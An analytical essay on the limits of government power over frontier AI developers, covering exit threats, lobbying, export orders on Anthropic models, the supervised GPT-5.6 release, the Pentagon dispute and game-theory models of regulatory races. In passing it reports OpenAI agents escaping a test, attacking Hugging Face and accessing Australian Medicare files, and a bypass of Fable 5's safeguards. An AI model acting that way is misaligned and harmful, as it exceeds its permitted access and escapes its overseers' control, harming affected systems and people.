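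To show that the groups influenced legislators, a researcher would need to compare legislators the groups supported or attacked with similar ones they ignored. If the targeted legislators became less willing to sponsor or vote for AI regulation, and nothing else explained the change, that would be good evidence. Interviews with staff about bills they had drafted and abandoned could help detect intimidation. The new Congress doesn't meet until January 2027, so any effect on its votes is still unknown.

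The elections show that the AI industry is politically divided. Anthropic funded one side, while the president of OpenAI and major AI investors funded the other. Employees can also constrain their company's leaders. After the Bores race, OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew from a plan to give Leading the Future another $25 million.

### When a threat to leave is believable

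Suppose a company makes a yearly profit V in some market, and a new rule would cost it C a year to obey. If the company stays, it makes V − C. If it leaves, it makes nothing there and bears a cost E, perhaps from closing offices or losing customers to rivals. Leaving is better only if C is greater than V + E. A company that makes $1 billion a year in a country would be worse off leaving over a rule that costs it $50 million a year.

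A government may still give in to a threat that the company would never carry out. Usually only the company knows what the rule would cost it. Officials can't easily estimate V either, because many AI companies lose money now in the hope of large profits later. They may decide that even a small chance of losing the company is too great a risk.

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company would try to comply with the EU's planned AI law but would "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't. Thierry Breton, the European commissioner responsible for the law, accused him of attempting blackmail. Two days after his remark, Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave. The company later opened several European offices, and in 2025 it signed the EU's code of practice.

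OpenAI's threat to leave looks like a bluff, but it was never fully tested. Altman's main worry was that the law might class ChatGPT and GPT-4 as high-risk, and the final version didn't do so automatically, so OpenAI never had to choose between leaving and obeying the rule it had objected to most.

Holding back one product costs a company much less than leaving a market, so the threat is more believable. Privacy concerns raised by the Irish data protection authority delayed the European Union launch of Google's chatbot Bard until July 2023, about four months after its first release. Meta said in July 2024 that it would withhold its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because European regulation was too unpredictable. Apple, which is not a frontier developer, delayed its AI features for iPhones in the EU and blamed the EU's competition rules for digital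 platforms. Most of those features arrived in April 2025.

These delays had more to do with privacy and competition law than with the AI law. They are also hard to interpret, since a company might release a product late because it is bargaining with regulators or because its lawyers haven't finished their work. Most of the products eventually reached Europe, which suggests that the market was worth the cost of compliance.

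The threat should work better against a small country, where V is lower. Singh and Reuel give Singapore as an example of a country whose dependence on technology companies could let those companies deter strict oversight just by threatening to move. They put the technology industry at 17.7 per cent of Singapore's GDP in 2024, but that figure covers far more than AI developers. They also don't describe a case in which such a threat changed Singapore's rules.

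Companies also sometimes blur the difference between moving their headquarters and leaving a market. In August 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety precautions for the most expensive models, and warned that it could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Wiener, the bill's sponsor, replied that it covered any developer doing business in California, wherever its offices were. A company could have escaped the rule only by giving up its Californian customers, but the governor still vetoed the bill.

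### Whether a frontier developer could leave the United States

For the United States, which hosts most frontier developers, the more worrying threat is that they will move abroad. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the American AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that this threat is not credible, because the president could stop a company from leaving and probably would.

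To escape American control, a company would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property. Export control law already covers advanced chips, and taking them out of the country counts as an export even if the company doesn't sell them. The president can tighten these controls without asking Congress. If he declares an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, he can also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to freeze assets and block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. Breaking either law can lead to prison.

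A company couldn't easily leave the United States in secret. Chip smugglers usually move a few thousand chips at a time, but a frontier developer would need to move millions. If it left the chips behind, it would have to find new ones, and the US government could press foreign manufacturers not to supply it by threatening their access to American equipment and software. Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which supply most of the data centres, have nearly all of their AI facilities in the United States. The company would also lose its American investors and any bank that wanted to keep doing business in the country. These obstacles would make E, as defined above, enormous.

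No frontier developer has tried to leave, so this is a prediction. Some of the legal claims could be challenged. For example, the emergency powers law exempts informational materials, and a company might argue that this covers its model weights. That exemption helped persuade American judges to block restrictions on TikTok in 2020. The government has a stronger case on chips, because they are physical goods already subject to export controls. Redwood Research also expects Washington to resist a gradual departure, but a company that only built its next few data centres abroad would be harder to accuse of leaving.

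The argument removes one reason for American governments to be timid about regulation. Companies still have the structural power that Lindblom described, because they can stay where they are and invest less. Some politicians also fear that strict rules would slow every American developer and help China, which could happen even if no company left.

### Companies that ask for rules

In September 2026, several frontier developers expressed support for regulation, contrary to Chesterman's assumption that they have little interest in it. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to improve its models more slowly. He proposed permanent access to companies for outside evaluators, common safety standards among the leading developers, and efforts to coordinate between democratic and authoritarian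 governments. According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's call. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, arguing that companies already had strong reasons to move at a safe pace.

Employees of AI companies made their own appeal in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter is some evidence of what people in the industry fear, but employees can want a slower pace even when their company's investors do not.

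The collective-action problem is a plausible reason for a company to want rules that it won't adopt alone. If a law slowed every developer, Anthropic could become more careful without losing its competitive position.

A less generous explanation is that rules protect companies from competition. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation for this reason. He noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not approved a single new major airline since its creation in 1938. This is one form of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

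Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, suspects something similar. Amodei had asked for a narrow exemption from that law so that rivals could discuss safety. Ferguson replied that companies seeking both regulation and an exemption wanted "barriers to entry", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He said this was his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. Fladgate also attributes to him the phrase "moat digging", which means established companies making it harder for newcomers to enter their market.

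The accusation that AI companies support rules to keep out competitors is stronger against some rules than others. A safety report that costs $5 million is trivial for OpenAI but could ruin a start-up. A law can exempt small companies, though, and SB 53 applies its strictest requirements only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. An agreed slowdown is harder to defend against this accusation. A slowdown that bound every developer could keep today's leaders ahead, but one that bound only the leaders would give smaller rivals time to catch up.

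Ferguson's suspicion isn't neutral either, since he had told a Senate hearing in April, before these requests, that broad, early regulation of AI was "a recipe for killing innovation" (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2026). Aidan Gomez, who made a similar complaint about Silicon Valley incumbents, runs Cohere, a smaller competitor. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for an exemption and said OpenAI had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks.

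The legal scholar Zephyr Teachout makes a broader criticism in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026). She argues that the companies want to replace existing law with something more comfortable, by gaining immunity from rules against collusion, a regulator that deals only with AI, and a federal law that overrides state laws. Her last point matters most for judging a call for national rules, because such rules could be a strict federal law that adds to what the states require, or a weak one that cancels state laws and could leave companies with fewer duties than before.

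Companies' positions on particular bills are therefore better evidence than their statements of principle. OpenAI's record is mixed. Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that a federal agency should license the most powerful models, eight months after his company argued for narrower rules in Europe. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, saying that such rules should come from the federal government. In May 2025, Altman told the Senate that requiring official approval before release would be "disastrous". He may have changed his mind again after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which would be reasonable given the new evidence, but the change would be easier to believe if OpenAI supported a specific and costly federal bill.

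Anthropic's record is more consistent. It asked for changes to SB 1047 and, after getting some of them, said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. It endorsed SB 53 in 2025, but that bill required little that Anthropic wasn't already doing, so the company gave up little by endorsing it.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss proposed a demanding test for capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). Anyone alleging capture should show what policy would have served the public, that the actual policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry set out to cause that shift and succeeded. The French and German proposal of 2023 comes fairly close to meeting this test, although those governments had their own reasons to want national champions. Ferguson's accusation doesn't meet it, because there was no policy yet for the companies to capture. Experts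 interviewed by Kevin Wei and colleagues for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024) worried mainly that industry influence would produce weak rules, badly aimed rules or none.

On 29 September, Amodei and Brockman joined other AI executives at a White House meeting that produced a voluntary safety pledge but no movement towards new regulation, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. On that occasion, the government seems to have been less willing to impose regulation than some of the companies were to accept it. But Brockman, whose company, OpenAI, had just called for mandatory rules, had also given $25 million to a group that wanted to keep federal rules light. These positions are compatible only if the mandatory rules OpenAI has in mind are also light.

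## What governments can still force AI companies to do

In June 2026, a single letter from the Commerce Department led Anthropic to switch off its two most powerful models for every customer in the world. This shows that the US government can control a frontier developer, even though the same administration settled for a voluntary pledge that September. Other governments have also forced technology companies to do expensive things, but some of these measures had a shaky legal basis and several lasted only weeks.

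### Chips, and a rule that Washington dropped

Since October 2022, the United States has required licences to sell China advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The Commerce Department imposes these controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it restrict exports of goods, software and technical knowledge for national security reasons. According to *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, the department expanded the controls in December 2024. It added 140 companies to its list of restricted buyers, extended the controls to the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and widened the Foreign Direct Product Rule. That rule covers goods made abroad with American technology, so Washington can stop a Taiwanese factory from supplying a Chinese customer.

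Chip companies complied with US export controls by designing products that fell just within the limits. Nvidia made slower chips for China, and when the Commerce Department tightened the limits in October 2023, it made another, the H20. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 too, which Nvidia warned investors could cost it $5.5 billion. By August the government was willing to let sales resume in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of a stronger chip, the H200, for 25 per cent. The controls have survived a change of administration, but how strict they are depends on the president's other goals at the time.

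US export controls on chips have also hurt Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for his company than money. DeepSeek still released a model in January 2025 that came close to the best American ones. The controls make training in China slower and more expensive, but they give the US government no say over how a Chinese company tests its models or when it releases them.

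The AI Diffusion Rule would have gone further by capping chip exports to most countries as well as controlling the weights of unpublished advanced models. Nvidia publicly attacked the rule. In May 2025, days before most of its requirements were due to apply, the new Trump administration rescinded it, saying that it had "stifled American innovation", according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The administration chose to do this without any court having struck the rule down.

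The rule would have created an export category for model weights. Because of that decision, the Commerce Department had no such category to use when it decided to control a frontier model thirteen months later.

### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in early June 2026. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Fable 5 has safeguards that limit its use for tasks such as finding software flaws. Mythos 5 lacks some of these safeguards, and Anthropic gave it to far fewer customers.

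The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable both models for everyone to be sure of complying. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality.

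The department used an "is informed" letter, a notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, and officials don't have to consult the public. They had already used such letters to block chip sales to China, but this was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

The government and Anthropic disagree about what prompted the order. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides (reportedly Amazon, an investor in Anthropic) had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models could find them without it. Anthropic had worked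 with the US government and others to test the safeguards before the launch. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* cites a report that officials did not object when Anthropic announced the release.

Whether the government was right depends partly on the standard it was applying. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, notes that Anthropic's defence makes sense if officials should restrict only models that add to what an attacker can already do. But officials might instead restrict any model with a dangerous ability, because nobody can take an ability back once it has spread. Checking for a dangerous ability is much easier than judging what a model adds, which requires current knowledge of comparable models worldwide. Hoefer suspects that agencies will drift towards the easier test whether or not it is better. He adds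 that CAISI gives the government some of the expertise it needs, but that the government has not published a standard telling companies which test results lead to which restrictions.

The order's legal basis was doubtful. The letter cited a regulation about military intelligence in a few countries, including Russia and China, but the order applied to foreigners from every country. The order also treated using a model as an export. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. But the Harvard Law Review essay argues that a company doesn't release the technology when someone sends a question and reads the answer, because that person never sees the model's weights or code. The Commerce Department had itself said in 2016 that potential access to a technology was not a release.

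The department could reply that a foreign company might send the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation that Anthropic has often complained about. The essay answers that an engineer can also work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the rules don't treat giving a foreigner the program as releasing the source code. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government and thinks some of the model's answers might count as controlled technology, but even he doubts that this would justify blocking all foreign use. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote use of American technology, which suggests that its members didn't think existing law clearly covered it.

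The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, while Anthropic's executives negotiated in Washington. The department eased some restrictions on Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* describes a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, which said that Anthropic had promised in return to address the models' security risks and to work with officials on "protocols and standards" for future ones. Anthropic restored Fable 5 widely but Mythos 5 only for vetted American organisations, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026).

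The order lasted eighteen days, but it is still the best evidence that governments can make a frontier developer change course. Anthropic obeyed within hours, before any judge had examined the order and while the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. The government also had reasons to settle quickly. Rozenshtein argues that a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry. Lindblom thought fear of losing investment would stop governments from acting, but here it may have shortened the order instead.

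### The supervised release of GPT-5.6

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, Trump had signed an executive order that made government review of frontier models voluntary. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) adds that nothing in the order authorises mandatory licensing. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that developers may give the government early access to a model for up to 30 days but don't have to. Agencies had 60 days to set a method for deciding which models the scheme should cover.

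OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6 before those 60 days were up. On 26 June it gave the model to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the company limited the release at the government's request and did not want such a process to become the "long-term default". In a memo leaked to The Information, Altman told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer. Lutnick then called him to warn OpenAI not to proceed without more agencies' consent.

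CAISI evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions, according to Quartz (2026). The government approved a general release on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began. About 20 partners had access in the meantime.

No published law required OpenAI to accept any of this. But the government had just forced its main competitor to withdraw two models, so refusing would have been risky. Ghaffary and Eastland report that OpenAI limited the release under pressure from the administration. OpenAI may also have wanted the approval for its own sake. Altman called the process "collaborative" and said that companies releasing powerful models need to be confident in their safety claims. The two-week delay was also a modest request. The episode shows that an American official can alter a release with a request, but it doesn't show what a company would do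 if the request were very burdensome and the government had no clear law to enforce it.

The review also covered only the release. Within days of the release, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, which a list of approved customers could not have prevented. In response, the congressmen Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act", which DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) describes. Their bill suggests that they thought the government's existing emergency powers were inadequate or at least unclear.

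### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US government has also used its position as a customer. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks. In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". According to Anthropic's account, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Neither side would give way on those two bans.

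In early March 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. The government usually reserves this label for companies tied to foreign adversaries and had reportedly never publicly applied it to an American company. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in their work for the department.

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains why the courts reached different results. One law applies only if there is a risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled on 27 August that a company openly enforcing the terms of its contract didn't fit that description, and set aside the designation. She also found that the Pentagon had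 violated Anthropic's right to free speech.

The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, refers to the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motives don't matter. He concluded that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system built on Claude would fail when needed. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected that Congress meant the law to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor must now agree to the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a threat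 to national security.

The case was still pending in late 2026. In October, Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposed American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 18 November, the administration urged the full court to deny the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

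The government clearly penalized Anthropic but didn't get it to change its policy. Anthropic could afford to refuse because the contract was small for a company valued at $965 billion and the designation didn't affect its other business. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the September ruling doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the federal government. But the export order in June affected every customer of two models, and Anthropic obeyed it the same evening. A government's leverage over a company depends largely on how much of the company's business it can reach.

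The dispute also weakens any assumption that stronger governments would make AI safer, because the Pentagon used its power to try to remove restrictions that a developer had put on its own model.

### China's campaign against its technology companies

The Chinese government went much further between 2020 and 2023. In November 2020, two days before the payments company Ant Group was due to hold what would have been the largest initial public offering in history, financial regulators summoned its executives and the stock exchange suspended the offering. In April 2021, the competition authority fined Ant's affiliate Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for abusing its dominant position. That July, days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York, the internet regulator ordered app stores to remove Didi's apps. Didi left the New York exchange the next year and paid a fine of about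 $1.2 billion under China's data and cybersecurity laws.

These companies apologised and restructured rather than fight the government in court or threaten to leave. Jack Ma, who founded Alibaba and Ant, gave up control of Ant in January 2023. Alibaba announced in March 2023 that it would split into six units, but that November it cancelled plans to separate its cloud business and blamed American chip controls. Chesterman's claim that China broke up its large technology companies therefore overstates what happened to Alibaba.

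The campaign wound down in July 2023 with a fine of about $1 billion for Ant. By then it had contributed to a fall of more than $1 trillion in the market value of Chinese technology companies, and the government was worried about slow growth and youth unemployment. In February 2025 Xi Jinping met Ma and other entrepreneurs and encouraged them to invest. China's government had the legal powers and the will, but it still eased off when the economic damage became uncomfortable. Lindblom wrote about market democracies, but the mechanism he described seems to apply to some extent in a one-party state too.

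China still requires companies that offer generative AI to the public to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities if their services could influence public opinion. The requirement took effect in August 2023, and Baidu, Alibaba and many others have complied. The assessments suggest that a government can require approval before release. But because they are largely about political content, they are weaker evidence that it will use that power to prevent accidents or cyberattacks.

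### What the European Union can demand

The European Union hosts few frontier developers, but it has the clearest written powers over all of them. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI law's duties on developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, and if these are insufficient, it can test the model and ask for access to the source code. It can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict sales of the model or withdraw it from the European market.

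A developer that breaks the rules or refuses such a demand can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

Before the Commission fines a company, it must explain what it thinks the company has done wrong and hear the company's reply. Under a related law on digital services, it opened a case against Elon Musk's platform X in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later. On that timetable, the absence of a fine against an AI developer before 2028 would be little evidence of weak enforcement.

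An earlier European case was resolved much faster. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI under EU privacy law to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after giving users more information about their data and a way to object to its use in training. Italy had no frontier developer, and the EU did not yet have an AI law. But the privacy law covered a market of about 450 million people, and other European authorities could have followed Italy's example. OpenAI might have been less accommodating if Italy had been alone.

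As Risse argued, Europe has much less leverage over training than over sales, and much of the law may not apply to a model that a developer keeps for its own use. American developers can also appeal to their own government for protection. Less than three weeks after the fine against X, the US State Department barred five Europeans from entering the country, accusing them of helping to censor Americans. One of them was Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had clashed with Altman. Europe's power over American companies therefore depends partly on how much retaliation from Washington it will accept.

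### Nationalisation

A government could go further and take over a frontier developer. Chesterman's precedent is the East India Company, which had its own army and ruled much of India until the British government took control in 1858. The takeover was gradual. Parliament put the Company under a government board in 1784, ended its monopoly on trade with India in 1813, and barred it from all trade from 1834. The state took its territories and army only after the Indian rebellion of 1857. Shareholders continued to receive dividends until 1874.

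Britain's takeover of the East India Company shows that a state can absorb even a company with its own soldiers. But it took more than 70 years and a catastrophe, and by 1858 the Company was already close to being an administrative arm of the government. A frontier AI developer, by contrast, is an operating business whose value depends heavily on staff who could resign.

An American president would need Congress's approval to take over an AI company. In 1952 Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled within two months that he had no authority to do so. The Constitution also requires the government to pay fair compensation, and at its 2026 valuation, Anthropic alone would cost roughly as much as the United States spends on defence in a year.

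Partial ownership is more realistic than full ownership. The US government took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and Quartz reports that in July 2026 Altman confirmed talks about a government stake in OpenAI. A stake would give officials a closer view of the company, but it would also give the government a financial interest in the company's growth, and so a new reason to regulate it lightly.

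### States that control little

Countries where AI companies are based have direct power over them and often over their chips, while the European Union's leverage comes mainly from access to its market. A country with a smaller market and no frontier developer can also set conditions on sales, but with less effect, and it has little control over what developers do abroad.

An OpenAI agent gained access to files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government learned of it only after a delay. To assess the damage, officials would need to know what the agent had opened or copied and whether it had entered other systems. Much of that evidence would be in OpenAI's logs. American investigators could get a warrant for logs held in California, but Australian investigators would need cooperation from OpenAI or help from the US authorities.

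Australia's computer crime offences can apply to an act committed abroad if the result occurs in Australia. But a prosecutor has to prove that somebody knowingly accessed data without permission, which is difficult when the company says its software did something nobody intended. Australia's data breach rules also fit poorly, because they require the organisation whose records were accessed to report the breach, and it can't report an intrusion it hasn't noticed.

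The European rules come closer to solving this problem. Developers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the Commission. Those that signed the EU's code of practice, including OpenAI, agreed to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. An intrusion into a European health system would probably qualify. The rule wouldn't have prevented the intrusion, but it would have limited how long the company could wait to report it.

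Australia could pass a similar rule and make it a condition of selling AI services in the country. It has already imposed costly conditions on American technology companies. Since December 2025, it has required social media platforms to keep out users under 16 or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. Within weeks, the platforms had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. Australia could therefore have demanded prompt notice from OpenAI, though it lacked the means to supervise the company's tests.

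A similar law might not have helped Britain when it had to wait for new American models in September. If Britain had required access, the companies would have had to choose between obeying a British law and following an American request, and they had more to fear from the American government.

### What was missing where governments held back

The table lists six measures that governments did not take and shows whether each of four conditions was present. Jurisdiction here means practical reach over the company or its activity, and legal authority means a law that clearly permits the measure. The entries are judgements based on the cases above.

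| What the government did not do | Jurisdiction | Legal authority | Expertise | Will |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States: require approval before every frontier release | Yes | No clear statute | Partial | Weak and inconsistent |
| United States: keep the controls on model weights in 2025 | Yes | Yes | Probably enough | No |
| China: continue its campaign after 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Faded as the costs grew |
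| European Union: supervise training in California | Weak | Partial | Growing | Untested |
| United Kingdom: test the newest models on time in September 2026 | Weak | No | Yes | Yes |
| Australia: secure prompt notice of the Medicare intrusion | Over local sales only | No clear duty on the developer | Unclear | Unclear |

A lack of expertise is never the only limit on what governments can do. The Commerce Department's lack of knowledge didn't stop it from issuing an order on Fable 5, though knowing more might have led it to issue a better order or none at all. The UK had the expertise but still couldn't get the models.

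For countries without a frontier developer, jurisdiction is the main obstacle to controlling how companies train and test their models. Jurisdiction is a weaker excuse for not regulating what companies sell, as Italy and Australia have shown.

The United States has jurisdiction, and it lacks legal authority largely by choice. Congress could pass a licensing law, and a leading developer had invited it to. Shortly before the Fable 5 order, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable, provided the law protected companies from political favouritism. The president's order of 2 June ruled out its own use as a basis for mandatory licensing. When officials became alarmed later that month, they had to improvise, using a telephone call and an export regulation about military intelligence.

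## Why each country may regulate less than all of them would prefer

Congress could pass a licensing law for frontier models, and American developers would struggle to escape it. But Congress might hold back if it expected China not to regulate its own developers, and China's leaders might hold back for the same reason. Both countries would then have weaker rules than either wanted, even though both governments had the power to regulate and wanted AI to be safer. Chesterman is referring to this collective-action problem when he writes that states fear driving innovation elsewhere. Whether countries face this problem depends on a few quantities, which a small model can make explicit.

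### A model with two countries

Suppose two identical countries each choose between strict and lax rules for AI. Strict rules in either country make accidents less likely, which gives each country a safety benefit b. Adopting strict rules costs a country c in inspectors, delays and products that its companies never build. If only one country is strict, it also loses business worth d to the other.

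The table uses invented values of b = 3, c = 4 and d = 2, and nobody has measured the real ones. If both countries are strict, each gets 2b − c = 2. If only one is strict, it gets b − c − d = −3 and its lax neighbour gets b + d = 5. If both are lax, each gets 0. Each cell gives the home country's result first and the neighbour's second.

| | Neighbour strict | Neighbour lax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Home country strict | 2, 2 | −3, 5 |
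| Home country lax | 5, −3 | 0, 0 |

The home country does better by being lax whether the neighbour is strict (5 rather than 2) or lax (0 rather than −3). The neighbour reasons the same way, so both are lax and get 0, although each would get 2 if both were strict. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A country that switches from lax to strict rules gains b and loses c + d, whatever its neighbour does, so it stays lax if b is less than c + d. The two countries would rather both be strict than both be lax if 2b is greater than c. The dilemma exists only when both conditions hold, which with these costs means b is between 2 and 6. If b were 1, a treaty requiring strict rules would make both countries worse off. If b were 7, each country would adopt strict rules without a treaty.

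Within that range, a country can have one of two reasons to stay lax. When b is less than c, the reason is free-riding, because the country would rather leave the effort to its neighbour even if no business ever moved. When b is greater than c but less than c + d, the country would regulate if it weren't afraid of losing business, and this fear is what can cause a race to the bottom.

### Rules that follow the customer

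Some rules apply to any company that sells in a country, wherever the company is based, which makes d smaller. A developer with European customers has to obey the EU's AI law whether its offices are in Paris or San Francisco, so it gains little by moving.

With the invented numbers, reducing d to zero makes the dilemma milder but doesn't remove it, because b is less than c. A country that is strict alone gets −1 instead of −3, and its lax neighbour gets 3 instead of 5, which is still more than the 2 each gets when both are strict. If b were 5, reducing d to zero would solve the problem, since a country acting alone would get 1 rather than −1. Market rules can therefore remove the fear of losing business, but they do nothing about free-riding. They also work less well against accidents that happen before anything is on sale, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents from a test in July 2026.

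### When safety requires everyone

In the basic model, each strict country makes the world somewhat safer on its own. But suppose the danger is an AI system that can help people make a new pathogen, and a single careless developer anywhere could release such a system. Strict rules in one country might then achieve almost nothing.

Suppose each country receives a benefit B = 8 only if both are strict, with c and d as before. Two strict countries now get 4 each. A country that is strict alone gets −6, its lax neighbour gets 2, and two lax countries still get 0. Each country does best by matching its neighbour. It gets 4 rather than 2 by being strict when the neighbour is strict, and 0 rather than −6 by being lax when the neighbour is lax. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. In international politics it is often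 called a trust dilemma.

In this case, being strict is in each country's own interest if it is confident enough that its neighbour will be strict too. If p is the probability that the neighbour is strict, being strict is the better choice when p is greater than (c + d)/B, which is 75 per cent with these numbers. If d were zero, the threshold would be 50 per cent. Rules based on where the customer is therefore help here too, because a country loses less if it is strict and its neighbour is not.

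Repeated dealings can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into something closer to a trust dilemma. Suppose the two countries in the original table choose again every year, and each stays strict until the other cheats, then stays lax. A country that cheats gains 3 in the first year and loses 2 in every later year. Cheating brings no net gain if the country values next year's results at 60 per cent or more of this year's. This works only if each country can see what the other has done and expects later years to matter. A government that expects the first powerful AI system to settle the contest permanently has much less reason to stay strict.

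### When only the lead matters

Politicians and companies often describe AI as a contest that one country will win. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri, in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes OpenAI's warning to the US government about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". If each country cares only about its position relative to the other, its result is its own score minus the other's. In the original table, both countries then get 0 if they are both strict or both lax. If only one is strict, it gets −8 and the other gets 8. Whatever one country gains the other loses, so the game is now zero-sum and they have nothing to gain from cooperating.

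The safety benefit cancels out because both countries receive it equally, and so would a catastrophe that harmed both equally. Hardly any government can think like this, since it would have to be indifferent between such a catastrophe and no catastrophe. If each country subtracts only half of its rival's score, being strict together is worth 1 to each, compared with 0 for being lax together. Both still prefer being strict together, though each is more tempted to be lax than if it counted only its own score.

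### Many countries of different sizes

Suppose there are ten identical countries, and each one that regulates strictly gives all ten a benefit of 3. A strict country loses 4 by regulating, and loses another 2 in business if any country is lax. If all ten are strict, each gets 26. A single lax country would get 45, because it would attract business from the other nine, so being a haven is very profitable when nearly everyone else is strict. But strict countries can gain from regulating even if most others don't join them. If only three were strict, each would get 3, compared with 0 if nobody regulated. Each of the three could still do better by leaving.

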